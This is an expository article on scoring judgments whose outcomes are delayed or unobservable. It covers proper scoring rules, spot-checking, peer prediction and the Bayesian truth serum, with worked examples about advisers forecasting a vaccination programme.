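# Scoring Judgments Before the Outcome Is Known: Peer Prediction, Truth Serums, Reciprocal Scoring and Intermediate Questions

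## Why a judgment is hard to score before its outcome is known

People usually judge a forecast by waiting to compare it with what happened, as weather services do every day. But many of the judgments that governments and companies most want are about outcomes that are decades away or that nobody will ever observe. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to score such judgments without the outcome, by comparing each report with other people's reports or with events that bear on the same question but happen sooner. They call this problem information elicitation without verification.

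Suppose that in 2026 a government asks several advisers, some human and some AI, for the probability that a ten-year vaccination programme will meet its goal. One says 80% and another says 55%. The government has to decide that year whether to fund the programme, and it wants to know whose forecast deserves weight. It would also like to pay the advisers in a way that rewards careful work and honest reporting. But the result won't be known until 2036, so the government can't yet score the forecasts against it.

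### Proper scoring rules

If the government knew the result, it could use a proper scoring rule, a formula that scores a stated probability against the outcome so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier, in 1950, as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The name came later, apparently from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005).

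Write p for the probability of success that an adviser states, and let y be 1 if the programme succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln p after a success and −ln(1 − p) after a failure, so it depends only on the probability the adviser gave to what actually happened. Both are penalties, and lower is better. Here is what an adviser can expect if she really believes that success is 80% likely:

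| Probability she states | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected plain distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.200 | 0.592 | 0.440 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 95% | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.230 |
| 100% | 0.200 | infinite | 0.200 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, she does best by saying 80%. The rule in the last column, the absolute difference between p and y, rewards her for exaggerating, even though it looks just as sensible. Under that rule she does best by saying 100%.

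Under the Brier score, an adviser who believes an event has probability q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her statement doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so she expects the smallest penalty when she states the probability she believes.

That calculation doesn't involve any other adviser, so honesty is her best policy whatever the rest of the panel does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. This holds only if she cares about her average payment and not about its spread, as Lehmann (2025) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. The guarantee also covers honesty but not rank, since Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can order the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A single result is also weak evidence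 of skill. If the programme fails, the adviser who said 55% scores better than the one who said 80%, even if 80% was the better reading of the evidence in 2026. Scores become informative as they accumulate over many questions.

When questions resolve quickly, the same scoring methods work for machines. Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on forecasting real events, uses the Brier score to compare their forecasts with the outcomes (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025).

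### Outcomes that come too late, or never

All the scoring methods above need a value for the outcome y. Lehmann sorts cases by who can observe the truth and when. If the person asking will observe it soon, as with next quarter's sales, a proper scoring rule works. The other cases are harder, and the vaccination programme can raise questions of every such kind.

Whether the programme meets its goal will be known only in ten years. For questions with longer horizons, the people who asked may not live to see the answer. One reason *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives for doing without outcomes is that a result can arrive "too far in the future to provide effective incentives".

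If the question is instead whether the programme would save more lives than spending the same money on clinics, the government will never be able to compare the results, because it will fund only one of them. Most advice is counterfactual in this way, because recommending one course of action means claiming that it is better than another. Lehmann groups such causal questions with long-term forecasts because in both cases the person asking cannot check the report against the truth when payment is due.

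Some questions never had a public answer, such as what an eyewitness saw at a crime the police officer did not see, or whether a patient drank during a drug trial. Miller and colleagues add the "quality" of a product, which may have no objective outcome. They also point out that a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate can always make the outcome agree with her low rating. Similarly, an adviser whose pessimism gets a programme cancelled ensures that it misses its goal.

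In the last kind of case, the outcome can be observed and the scoring rule is proper, but the forecaster can't be rewarded if the event happens. Suppose a firm asks an employee for the chance that it goes bankrupt next quarter, and she believes it is 10%. If the firm fails, nobody will be there to pay her. Her score therefore matters to her only if the firm survives, and in that case reporting a probability of p gives her a Brier penalty of p². Her best report is zero, even though she believes the risk is 10%. Lehmann makes the same point about experts who estimate the risk of a global catastrophe.

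### Checking only some judgments, or checking them late

A proper scoring rule can reward honesty without scoring every judgment against its outcome. Suppose the government promises each adviser $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), but pays only if a lottery picks her judgment for evaluation, with a 1 in 20 chance. Without the lottery, an adviser who believes 80% expects $840 from saying so and $817.50 from saying 95%. With it, she expects $42 and about $40.88. The honest report still has the higher expected payment, because multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant never changes which report is best. The government can restore the original stakes by multiplying the prize by 20, if the adviser does not mind the added risk.

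This is useful wherever truth is obtainable but expensive. In Lehmann's example, experts will state their honest beliefs about whether each of ten scientific studies would replicate, so long as there is some chance that somebody reruns at least one of them. *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (Social Science Space, 2020) reports that a research programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, took a similar approach, gathering forecasts on a large set of published claims although researchers tried to replicate only a few.

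The chance of being checked must not depend on the outcome, however. Suppose the government evaluates 10% of programmes that succeed, because ministers like to publicise them, and only 5% of those that fail. An adviser who thinks a programme has an 80% chance of success does best by stating 0.8 × 0.10 ÷ (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 89%. The bankruptcy case is the extreme form of this distortion, because failures are never checked.

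Crowdsourcing firms use a method similar to the lottery, called spot-checking. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes it as comparing a worker's reports with the truth on a small fraction of questions whose answers are already available. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) finds that enough random checks make honesty a dominant strategy without any comparison between workers. It also finds that many of the known designs for peer prediction, which pays a report according to how well it predicts another respondent's report, do not reduce the number of checks needed when added to spot-checking. This is a strong argument for obtaining some true answers wherever possible. But spot checks work because the worker cannot tell which questions will be checked. An adviser can tell a forecast for 2036 from one for next month, and so can take care over the short-term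 questions and guess at the long-term ones.

Delay can also distort the forecasts themselves, most visibly in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who sees a contract at $0.50 and believes the true chance is 60%. She expects to gain ten cents, a 20% return. That is excellent if the market resolves tomorrow, but if it resolves in five years, a bond at 4% a year earns slightly more with no risk, so she leaves the price uncorrected. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found the pattern this predicts in transaction records. Prices matched the frequency of outcomes reasonably well close to expiry, but for distant events, likely outcomes were underpriced and unlikely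 ones overpriced.

The two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest on open positions. Too few long-dated markets have closed since they began doing so to measure the effect, so Maresca simulated it with language models as traders. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added 0.72 percentage points of pricing bias, while an extension of an earlier theoretical model predicted roughly 6 points. Interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy, and the share of wealth that traders put into the market rose from 17% to 62%. The opportunity-cost part of the problem therefore looks fixable by paying interest, though simulated traders may be more textbook-rational than people, and results over two years may not hold over ten.

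At a 5% discount rate, a payment due in 2036 is worth 61 cents on the dollar in 2026. With the 1-in-20 lottery as well, the government must multiply its prize about 33-fold to keep the original incentive. Even if it does so and the advisers trust it to pay, it needs to know in 2026 whose judgment is good and won't find out until 2036, when the human advisers may have retired. An AI developer who wants to train a model on the score cannot use one that arrives a decade after the training run.

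### Signals, priors and the two-signal example

The government does have several reports on the same question in 2026. If each adviser has learned something about the programme, their reports should be related, and a payment scheme may be able to use that relation.

A signal is the private evidence that one respondent holds about the question. A common prior is the assumption that respondents would all hold the same beliefs if none had a private signal, so any disagreement comes from evidence rather than temperament. Once an adviser's pay depends on what others report, she is playing a game with them. The natural guarantee is then a truthful equilibrium, in which nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. This is weaker than the guarantee a proper scoring rule gives. There can also be an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone's reports ignore their signals and again nobody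 gains by changing. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that any scheme with a finite list of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium. Good design can make it less attractive or less obvious but cannot remove it.

We use the following example throughout. Before anyone investigates, the programme has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each adviser runs a private study, which has an 80% chance of coming out favourable if the programme will succeed and a 20% chance if it will fail. Given the outcome, the studies are independent, so one adviser getting a misleading sample doesn't make a peer more likely to get one.

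Of 100 such programmes, 50 will succeed and 50 will fail. An adviser's study is favourable for 40 of the programmes that succeed and 10 of those that fail. Since 40 of the 50 favourable studies are of programmes that succeed, an adviser who sees a favourable study should believe the programme has an 80% probability of success.

When an adviser's study is favourable, a peer's study is also favourable in 32 of the 40 successes and 2 of the 10 failures, which is 34 cases out of 50, or 68%. By symmetry, an adviser with an unfavourable study puts the chance of success at 20% and the chance that a peer's study is favourable at 32%. Everything that follows relies on the gap between 68% and 32%, because it means that an adviser's evidence about the programme is also evidence about her peers, and the government can observe what they report.

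Paying an adviser by a proper scoring rule also gives her a reason to do the study. If she skips it, she can do no better than state 50%, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. Doing the study improves her expected score to 0.16 (lower is better). A flat fee pays the same either way, so it gives her no reason to do the study, even if she is honest about the little she knows.

### Paying for agreement

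The simplest substitute for the truth is another person's answer. Output agreement rewards respondents for giving the same answer as another respondent, or one close to it. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, by von Ahn and Dabbish, describes its best-known use, a game they put online in August 2003. The server paired strangers at random and showed both the same picture. They could not communicate, and they scored when they typed the same word. Nobody asked them to describe the picture, but it was all they had in common. In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels. Fifteen outside raters then looked at a sample of 20 pictures with six labels each. On average, they judged that 85% of the labels would help to describe the picture and that under 2% had nothing to do with it.

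Agreement can produce good data, but the first word a pair agreed on was often as general as "man" or "picture". The designers therefore made each agreed word off-limits for later pairs, who had to find a more specific one. This did not fully solve the problem. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic (2007), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that guessed likely words from the labels already attached to a picture, without seeing the picture itself. It agreed with its human partner on 69% of images.

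Lehmann gives an example of the information that gets lost. A player sees a lynx and knows that it is an Iberian lynx. Her partner probably does not know this, so she types "lynx", because the scheme rewards her for leaving out the one detail she could have added.

The same thing happens to the advisers, to a greater degree. Suppose the government pays each adviser more the smaller the squared gap between her stated probability and a peer's. Her best report is then the average of what she expects the peer to state. If she has a favourable study and believes her peer is honest, she expects the peer to say 80% with probability 68% and 20% with probability 32%, so she reports the average, 60.8%. But her peer can work this out too, and so will state 60.8% or 39.2% instead of 80% or 20%, which moves her best report to 53.9%. Another round moves it to 51.4%. The reports stop changing only at 50%,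 the probability everyone held before anyone ran a study.

Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that when people report an average or expected value under such a payment, this chain of reasoning always ends at the value implied by the group's common knowledge, meaning what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on. They do not claim that real people reason through every round. The 50% result shows which report the payment encourages and should not be read as a prediction about a real panel.

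With plain yes-or-no reports, whether rewarding agreement discourages honesty depends on the prior. In the two-signal example, an adviser who reports her study honestly matches an honest peer 68% of the time, and one who lies matches 32% of the time, so honesty is an equilibrium. (Always saying "favourable" is also an equilibrium. It earns a higher reward because everyone matches every time, but the reports are uninformative.) If the prior rises to 90% and the studies stay the same, an adviser with an unfavourable study still thinks it about 62% likely that her peer's was favourable, so she does better by hiding hers. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation. She still expects the next buyer to be happy, so a reward for agreement discourages her from reporting the bad experience. Rewarding agreement can therefore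 suppress surprising reports, the ones a government would most want to hear before it commits ten years of funding.

Waggoner and Chen also construct a case in which two players are certain of the right answer but both give the wrong one. There are three possible states of the world, with probabilities 40%, 35% and 25%. The right answer is A in the 40% state and B in the other two. One player can tell only whether the world is in the 40% state, and the other only whether it is in the 25% state. In the 25% state, both know that the answer is B. But the first player thinks the 35% state is more likely, and in that state the second player would lean towards A. So the first player says A to match. The second player foresees this and also says A.

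Output agreement is still useful when the buyer wants common knowledge, as in labelling pictures of dogs. A panel of specialists may also have a great deal of knowledge in common, and Waggoner and Chen suggest choosing the group with that in mind. But when the judgment is about a ten-year programme, the government could have obtained the common knowledge without paying for it.

A better payment formula does not remove the difficulty by itself. If one adviser has run a study and her peers have not, their reports will be the same whatever she found. The report that pays her best after a favourable study therefore also pays her best after an unfavourable one, so no formula that depends only on the reports can make honesty pay strictly more in both cases. Waggoner and Chen conclude from this that a scheme can draw out private signals only if its designer already knows how the respondents' signals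 are related, or limits its use to groups whose signals are related in some suitable way.

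## How peer prediction pays a report for what it says about other reports

If the government knows how its advisers' signals are related, it can fix the problem with paying for agreement by using peer prediction. Under this method, which Miller and colleagues proposed, the government pays each adviser according to how well her report predicts a peer's report.

### The method, step by step

1. The government writes down the prior and the signal probabilities (50% and 80% in the two-signal example).
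2. Each adviser privately reports her signal, "favourable" or "unfavourable", and nothing else.
3. The government picks a peer for each adviser and uses Bayes' rule to turn her report into a probability that the peer will report "favourable". This is 68% if she reports a favourable study and 32% if she reports an unfavourable one.
4. It applies a proper scoring rule to that probability, with the peer's actual report as the outcome.

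For example, a prediction can be scored as 1 − (outcome − prediction)², where the outcome is 1 if the peer reports "favourable" and 0 otherwise. This is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| Her report | Implied prediction | Score if peer reports "favourable" | Score if peer reports "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 68% | 1 − 0.32² = 0.8976 | 1 − 0.68² = 0.5376 |
| Unfavourable | 32% | 1 − 0.68² = 0.5376 | 1 − 0.32² = 0.8976 |

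Suppose her study is favourable and her peer is honest. He will then report "favourable" with probability 68%. If she is honest too, her expected score is 0.68 × 0.8976 + 0.32 × 0.5376 = 0.782. If she lies, it is 0.68 × 0.5376 + 0.32 × 0.8976 = 0.653.

Honesty gives her the best expected score for the same reason that the Brier score is proper. Her expected score falls by the squared gap between the prediction her report implies and the one she believes. That gap is zero if she reports honestly, while lying lowers her expected score by (0.68 − 0.32)² = 0.1296. Her peer faces the same calculation, so each of them would do worse by lying when the other is honest, which makes honesty a strict equilibrium. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself, but she has to trust the government to do it correctly.

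In this symmetrical example the table scores a match higher, as output agreement does. The two methods differ when the prior is lopsided. With the earlier 90% prior, output agreement led an adviser to hide an unfavourable study. Under peer prediction, the government translates "favourable" into a prediction of 78.4% and "unfavourable" into 61.5%. The adviser with the unfavourable study then expects a score of 0.763 if she reports it honestly and 0.735 if she hides it. The government has already allowed for the high prior in its translation, so she has no reason to shade her report towards it.

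Real evidence is seldom just good or bad. With two possible outcomes, Miller and colleagues show that the operator (whoever runs the scheme) can divide the probability of success into equal bands and ask the adviser which band contains her belief. Under the quadratic rule used here, her best choice is to name that band truthfully. They leave open whether this works with more than two outcomes.

Advisers can also report in turn, each scored against the next, which lets later advisers use what earlier ones found. But the last adviser has no one after her to be scored against, so she has no reason to be honest. The adviser before her then has no reason either, and so on back to the first. The solution is to keep the last three reports secret until all three are in and score those advisers against one another in a ring.

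### Covering the cost of a study

Now suppose the study costs the adviser $100. If she skips it, she thinks her peer is equally likely to report either way, so she expects a score of 0.7176 whatever she reports. Doing the study raises her expected score to 0.7824, a gain of 0.0648. If the government pays α dollars per point, the study is worth doing when 0.0648α exceeds $100, so α must be above about $1,543. Miller and colleagues give the general condition as α > c ÷ (Z(1) − Z(0)), where c is the cost of getting the signal, Z(1) is the expected score with the signal and Z(0) is the best expected score without it. The honest report is still the best one when every payment is multiplied by α.

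At $1,543 a point, an honest adviser would collect about $1,207 on average for a study that costs $100. The government can recover much of that by subtracting a constant from every payment, without changing her incentives. How much it can recover depends on whether she can lose money. If she can, the government can pay her $278 when the reports match and charge her $278 when they don't, for an average payment of $100, which just covers the study. If she can't, it has to pay $556 for a match and nothing otherwise, for an average of $378.

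All of this assumes that her peer did his study too. If he guessed, his report is unrelated to her evidence, so she gains nothing by collecting it.

### Evidence that says something about peers

An adviser's signal is stochastically relevant to a peer's signal if each value of hers leads her to a different belief about his. The example meets this condition because 68% and 32% differ. If they were equal, both reports would lead to the same prediction and the same pay.

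Miller and colleagues show that the condition fails only by numerical coincidence when every respondent draws the same kind of signal and different underlying states produce different signals. Zhang and Chen (2014) prove in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* that no payment scheme can work without it, because if two signals lead to the same beliefs about everyone else's signals, no scheme can make honest reporting of them strictly best, even if the operator knows exactly how the signals arise. Zhang and Chen also relax the condition slightly, requiring only that an adviser's signal change her beliefs about the other reports taken together, rather than about each peer separately.

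This is less reassuring for a ten-year programme than for restaurant reviews, because policy advisers don't all receive the same kind of signal. Suppose a lawyer on the panel discovers that the programme's legal authority may lapse in 2031. The other advisers have studied only the vaccine, and the legal risk is unrelated to anything they found. Her discovery may be the most important fact the panel has, but it doesn't change what she expects the others to report, so a payment that depends on their reports can't reward her for disclosing it.

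Even when the condition holds, the incentive to report honestly may be tiny. Suppose each study points the right way only 55% of the time, which may be closer to what anyone can learn today about an outcome in 2036. Two honest reports then match 50.5% of the time, and lying lowers the expected score by 0.0001 of a point instead of 0.1296. To make a $100 study worthwhile, α has to exceed $2 million. If advisers can't lose money, each would receive $20,000 for a match and nothing otherwise, which averages about $10,100.

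### Caring only about the payment

The proof also assumes that advisers care only about getting the highest average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that existing schemes rely on this assumption and can fail when an adviser's satisfaction is not a linear function of her score.

With the 90% prior, for example, a "favourable" report earns 0.953 if the peer's report is also favourable and 0.386 if it isn't. An "unfavourable" report is safer because it earns 0.852 if the peer's report is favourable and 0.621 if it isn't. An adviser with a favourable study expects 0.831 from honesty and 0.802 from lying. But if she has no other income and her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her pay, a common model of caution about risk, she values honesty as much as a guaranteed 0.784 and lying as much as a guaranteed 0.796. She therefore reports "unfavourable" despite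 her favourable study.

Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that the score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. Another option is to score her against many peers and pay the average. This removes the risk of drawing one unrepresentative peer, but not the risk that comes from not knowing whether the programme is good. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* looks for schemes in which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score, so that anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one would report honestly.

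A stake in the decision is harder to deal with. Miller and colleagues treat it like the cost of effort, as something a large enough α can outweigh. In the two-signal example, an adviser who would gain $10,000 from reporting "favourable" needs an α above about $77,000 to stay honest. To set α, the government would have to know roughly how large her stake is. Lehmann treats advisers who care about the decision itself as a separate problem that needs different mechanisms, and notes that people who advise policy-makers usually have political beliefs. Most advisers on a public vaccination programme probably care about the decision in this way.

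### What the operator has to know

The most demanding premise is that the government knows the advisers' prior and how their signals arise. Suppose it assumes a 50% prior when the advisers actually hold 90%. It still translates a favourable report into a 68% chance that a peer's report is favourable, and an unfavourable one into 32%. An adviser with an unfavourable study believes that this chance is 61.5%. Under the quadratic rule she does best with the prediction nearer to her belief, which is 68%, so she misreports her study as "favourable", the same fault as in output agreement. In this example, honest reporting remains best as long as the advisers' real prior lies between 20% and 80%.

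Miller and colleagues propose estimating the prior from past ratings, for instance by counting how many earlier products got favourable ratings from 10% of users, from 20%, and so on. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), object that this is circular. If people rated honestly in the past without the scheme, it is unnecessary, and if they didn't, their ratings can't be used to estimate the true prior. Independently checked ratings would solve this problem, but few earlier programmes are likely to be similar enough to a new ten-year one to provide them.

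Respondents may also not share a single prior. Lehmann reports that in publicly available forecasting data, they often start from very different beliefs. An adviser may know things about her peers that the government has not allowed for. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a mixed review panel who can guess how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. Her best report then depends partly on that guess, so she has some reason to move her rating toward what she expects them to say. Miller and colleagues suggest asking her to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view, so that she can also report what she knows about the others' views.

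### Doing without the operator's prior

Witkowski and Parkes show that asking advisers for their priors as well, as Miller and colleagues suggest, fails if an adviser reports everything at once. In the two-signal example, someone with a 50% prior and an unfavourable study sees a 32% chance that a peer has a favourable study, and so does someone with a prior of about 6% and a favourable study. The two would be paid the same, so the first loses nothing by posing as the second.

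Their solution is to ask each adviser for two forecasts of a peer's signal, one before she sees her evidence and one after. Suppose one adviser starts with a 50% prior and another with 90%, and each sees an unfavourable study. The first adviser's forecast that a peer saw a favourable study drops from 50% to 32%, and the second's from 74% to 61.5%. The second adviser's final forecast is still higher than the first's initial one, but both forecasts fell, so the operator can infer that both studies were unfavourable without knowing either prior.

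The operator then scores both of an adviser's forecasts against the signal it has inferred for a peer, and adds the two scores. Each forecast earns its highest expected score if it is honest. The signal that the operator infers from her own forecasts affects only other people's pay, so she has nothing to gain by distorting it. Advisers don't need to share a prior or know one another's, as long as they all believe that seeing a favourable study makes it more likely that a peer saw one too.

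In exchange, the operator has to collect two probabilities instead of one word, and the method handles only signals with two values. The operator also has to get the first forecast before the evidence arrives. A travel site can do this by asking a customer when she books a hotel and again after her stay. But a vaccine specialist has been gathering evidence for years before the government approaches her, so her first forecast already reflects most of what she knows. The method could reward her for what she learns from a new study whose release the government controls, but not for the expertise she already had.

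Witkowski and Parkes also have a version in which the adviser's second answer is just her signal. The operator then calculates her second forecast as (1 − 2δ)y + 2δx, where y is her first forecast and x is 1 for a favourable signal and 0 for an unfavourable one. With y at 50% and δ at 0.2, this gives 70% or 30%, close to what she would have said. But δ must be no larger than the gap between any adviser's belief after a favourable signal and after an unfavourable one, which is 0.36 here. The operator therefore no longer needs to know the prior, but it does need to know a lower bound on this gap.

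Zhang and Chen have another adviser do the calculation. Three advisers, Ann, Ben and Cara, report their signals, and then Ben sees Ann's report and predicts Cara's. The operator pays Ann for the accuracy of Ben's prediction. If Ben's own study was favourable, he puts the chance that Cara's was too at 76% if Ann reports "favourable" and 50% if she reports "unfavourable". If Ann's study was favourable, her expected payment, averaged over what Ben may have found, is 0.798 for an honest report and 0.728 for a lie. The method works for signals with any number of values. It requires at least three people and a second round of questions, and Ann's signal must help Ben predict Cara's even after he has taken his own into account. The advisers must also share a prior, though the operator doesn't know it, and Ben must be able to update correctly on Ann's report.

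Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, reduce the burden to one answer per person. Two people give their signals and the third gives a forecast. They argue that a human predictor has an advantage over a formula fitted to past reports. For example, a reviewer may like a paper but know that its topic is unpopular. A colleague making the prediction can allow for that, but the formula would not.

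Other methods keep the question simple but need more data. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) uses the published distribution of earlier reports in place of the prior, and pays more for matching on a rare answer than on a common one. Respondents can update their beliefs by different amounts, provided that observing an answer raises its probability by a larger proportion than that of any other answer. The method suits a stream of reports about the same thing, such as air pollution in a city. With few earlier reports, the published distribution may be far from what respondents believe, and the guarantee of truthful reporting is weaker.

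The operator can also learn how reports are related by giving the same people many similar tasks. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) works out how many tasks are needed. It looks for a payment to two respondents that never rises in expectation when either one garbles her reports, and that is zero in expectation when their reports are unrelated. With a fixed set of three or fewer shared tasks, the only such payment is zero. Four tasks are enough for a nonzero payment if the reports are yes-or-no. A panel that judges a single vaccination programme has only one task, so it can't use a nonzero payment of this kind.

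### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem proves that honesty is a strict equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. As under output agreement, advisers who all report "favourable" every time earn more than they would by reporting honestly, here 0.898 instead of 0.782, without running a study. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that, for a large class of schemes that do not use the operator's prior, honesty can never pay strictly more than an arrangement in which everyone swaps the labels, saying "favourable" for "unfavourable" and vice versa.

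Honest reports can also be wrong. The original method gives the government an honest account of what each study found, which the government must turn into a forecast using the same prior and signal probabilities it used to set the payments. In 100 programmes like the one in the example, two honest advisers will both report "favourable" for 34, and 32 of those will succeed. In the other two cases both studies were misleading, but the advisers receive the same payment.

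## How the Bayesian truth serum rewards answers more common than predicted

Peer prediction requires the government to know what its advisers believed before they ran their studies. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a method that gets that information from the advisers. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer, then gives the highest rewards to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Because everyone can respond in one sitting, the method can also reward a vaccine specialist for expertise she already had, which before-and-after forecasts cannot do.

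### The formula

Suppose the government asks a large panel whether the programme is more likely to succeed than to fail. Each adviser says yes or no and predicts what percentage of the panel will say yes. Her score, in the notation of Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, is

ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(pⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

In this formula, k is the answer she gave, x̄ₖ is the share of the panel that gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of n predictions). pⱼ is her prediction of the share giving answer j, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

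The part before the plus sign is the information score. It is positive if her answer is more common than the panel predicted and negative if it is less common. The rest is the prediction score, a logarithmic scoring rule that treats the panel's answers as the outcome. It is zero if she predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise. The weight α can be any positive number. If it is 1, the panel's scores add up to zero, so the government has to add a flat fee if it wants to pay the advisers anything on average. It also has to forbid predictions of exactly 0%, because a single one makes the geometric mean zero and the score infinite.

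### Why honest people expect their own answer to be underestimated

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated tend to think it is more common than others do. Suppose they guess that 60% of the population has exaggerated, while everyone else guesses 30%. An exaggerator who knows this expects the average prediction to fall between 30% and 60%. Her own best estimate is 60%, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. Someone who has never exaggerated expects 70% to say "no" and expects the average prediction of "no" to be lower than that. Both therefore expect to score best by answering honestly, even if they know they are in the minority.

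The argument depends on people treating their own view as evidence about other people's, and there is good evidence that they do. In 1977 Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be than those who were not. Psychologists called this the "false consensus" effect and regarded it as a bias. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be a sensible inference from a sample of one, and the truth serum relies on that interpretation.

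### The two-signal example with a large panel

In the two-signal example, an adviser with a favourable study says yes and predicts that 68% of the panel will say yes. An adviser with an unfavourable study says no and predicts that 32% will say yes. If the programme is going to succeed, 80% of a large panel will have favourable studies and say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.68^0.8 × 0.32^0.2, or 58.5%, and the information score for "yes" is ln(0.80 ÷ 0.585), or +0.31. The other scores are calculated the same way.

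| If the programme will | Answer | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Yes | 80% | 58.5% | +0.31 |
| Succeed | No | 20% | 37.2% | −0.62 |
| Fail | Yes | 20% | 37.2% | −0.62 |
| Fail | No | 80% | 58.5% | +0.31 |

An adviser with a favourable study puts the chance of success at 80%. If she says yes, she expects 0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 0.621, or +0.13. If she says no, she expects −0.8 × 0.621 + 0.2 × 0.313, or −0.43. Her best prediction is 68% whichever answer she gives, and its expected score is −0.13 when α is 1. Her expected total is therefore zero if she is honest and −0.56 if she lies.

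Paying for agreement would also have worked in this symmetrical example, but when the prior was 90%, it led an adviser to hide an unfavourable study. Under the truth serum, she expects an information score of +0.13 from reporting her study as unfavourable and −0.31 from reporting it as favourable. Most of the panel probably disagrees with her, but the panel also expects that, so a favourable report gains few points if such reports are common and loses many if they aren't. The government can use the truth serum without knowing that the prior is 90%.

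The method can also reward effort. With the earlier 50% prior, an adviser who skips her study can do no better than guess and predict an even split, which gives her an expected total of −0.35. To make a $100 study worthwhile, the government has to pay about $289 a point, plus a flat fee of $100 to cover the study's cost. If the programme is going to succeed, four-fifths of the honest advisers receive about $180 each, and the other fifth, whose studies misled them, have to pay about $220 each. The government can settle these payments in 2026 because they depend only on the panel's answers. But a low score on one question doesn't show that an adviser lied or was careless. Weaver and Prelec compare it to a wrong answer on the SAT, the American college entrance test, where a student does best by giving the answer she believes is right but may still be wrong.

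### What the guarantee requires

Prelec proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium if respondents share a common prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and are so numerous that no single response noticeably changes the share of each answer. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. The theory implies, for instance, that everyone who gives the same answer will make the same prediction, but in practice these predictions vary considerably. Lehmann points out that researchers could compare these predictions to check whether respondents share a prior, but found no study that reported doing so. Other equilibria also exist, and groups can collude to raise their scores.

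The method works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, so it can't directly score one adviser's estimate of 80% against another's 55%. The government could ask the panel to choose among bands of probability, but each extra band leaves fewer answers in each. Lehmann notes that a prediction that one respondent in sixteen will choose some answer means little unless there are at least sixteen respondents. Few governments have sixteen specialists on a single programme.

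Several later methods work with small groups. The robust Bayesian truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes needs only three people, though it still assumes a common prior and handles only yes-or-no signals. With Ann, Ben and Cara again, the operator takes Ben's prediction about Cara and moves it up by, say, 20 percentage points if Ann reports a favourable study, or down by 20 if she reports an unfavourable one. The operator then pays Ann for the accuracy of the adjusted prediction under a quadratic rule, so she expects to earn more the closer that prediction is to her own belief. Ben's prediction already reflects his own study, so adding a favourable study from Ann can only raise the estimate, and adding an unfavourable one can only lower it. She therefore wants the operator to move his prediction in the direction her study points, even if she doesn't know what he predicted.

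Radanovic and Faltings extended this approach to questions with more than two answers. They also designed a version that, according to Lehmann, needs neither a large crowd nor a common prior and penalises people whose predictions are inconsistent with their answers.

Cvitanić and co-authors proposed choice-matching in 2019. It pays each respondent partly for her own predictions and partly for the predictions of other people who chose the same answer. In the two-signal example, an adviser with a favourable study thinks the right prediction is 68%. If she says yes, the operator groups her with people who also predicted 68%. If she lies, it groups her with people who predicted 32%, and she expects their predictions to score badly. With the quadratic score used for peer prediction and equal weight on the two parts, she expects a score of 0.782 if she is honest and 0.718 if she lies. Choice-matching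 is easier to explain than a ratio of logarithms, but it works only if other people choose each answer and people who choose the same answer tend to make similar predictions.

### Using surprise to choose an answer

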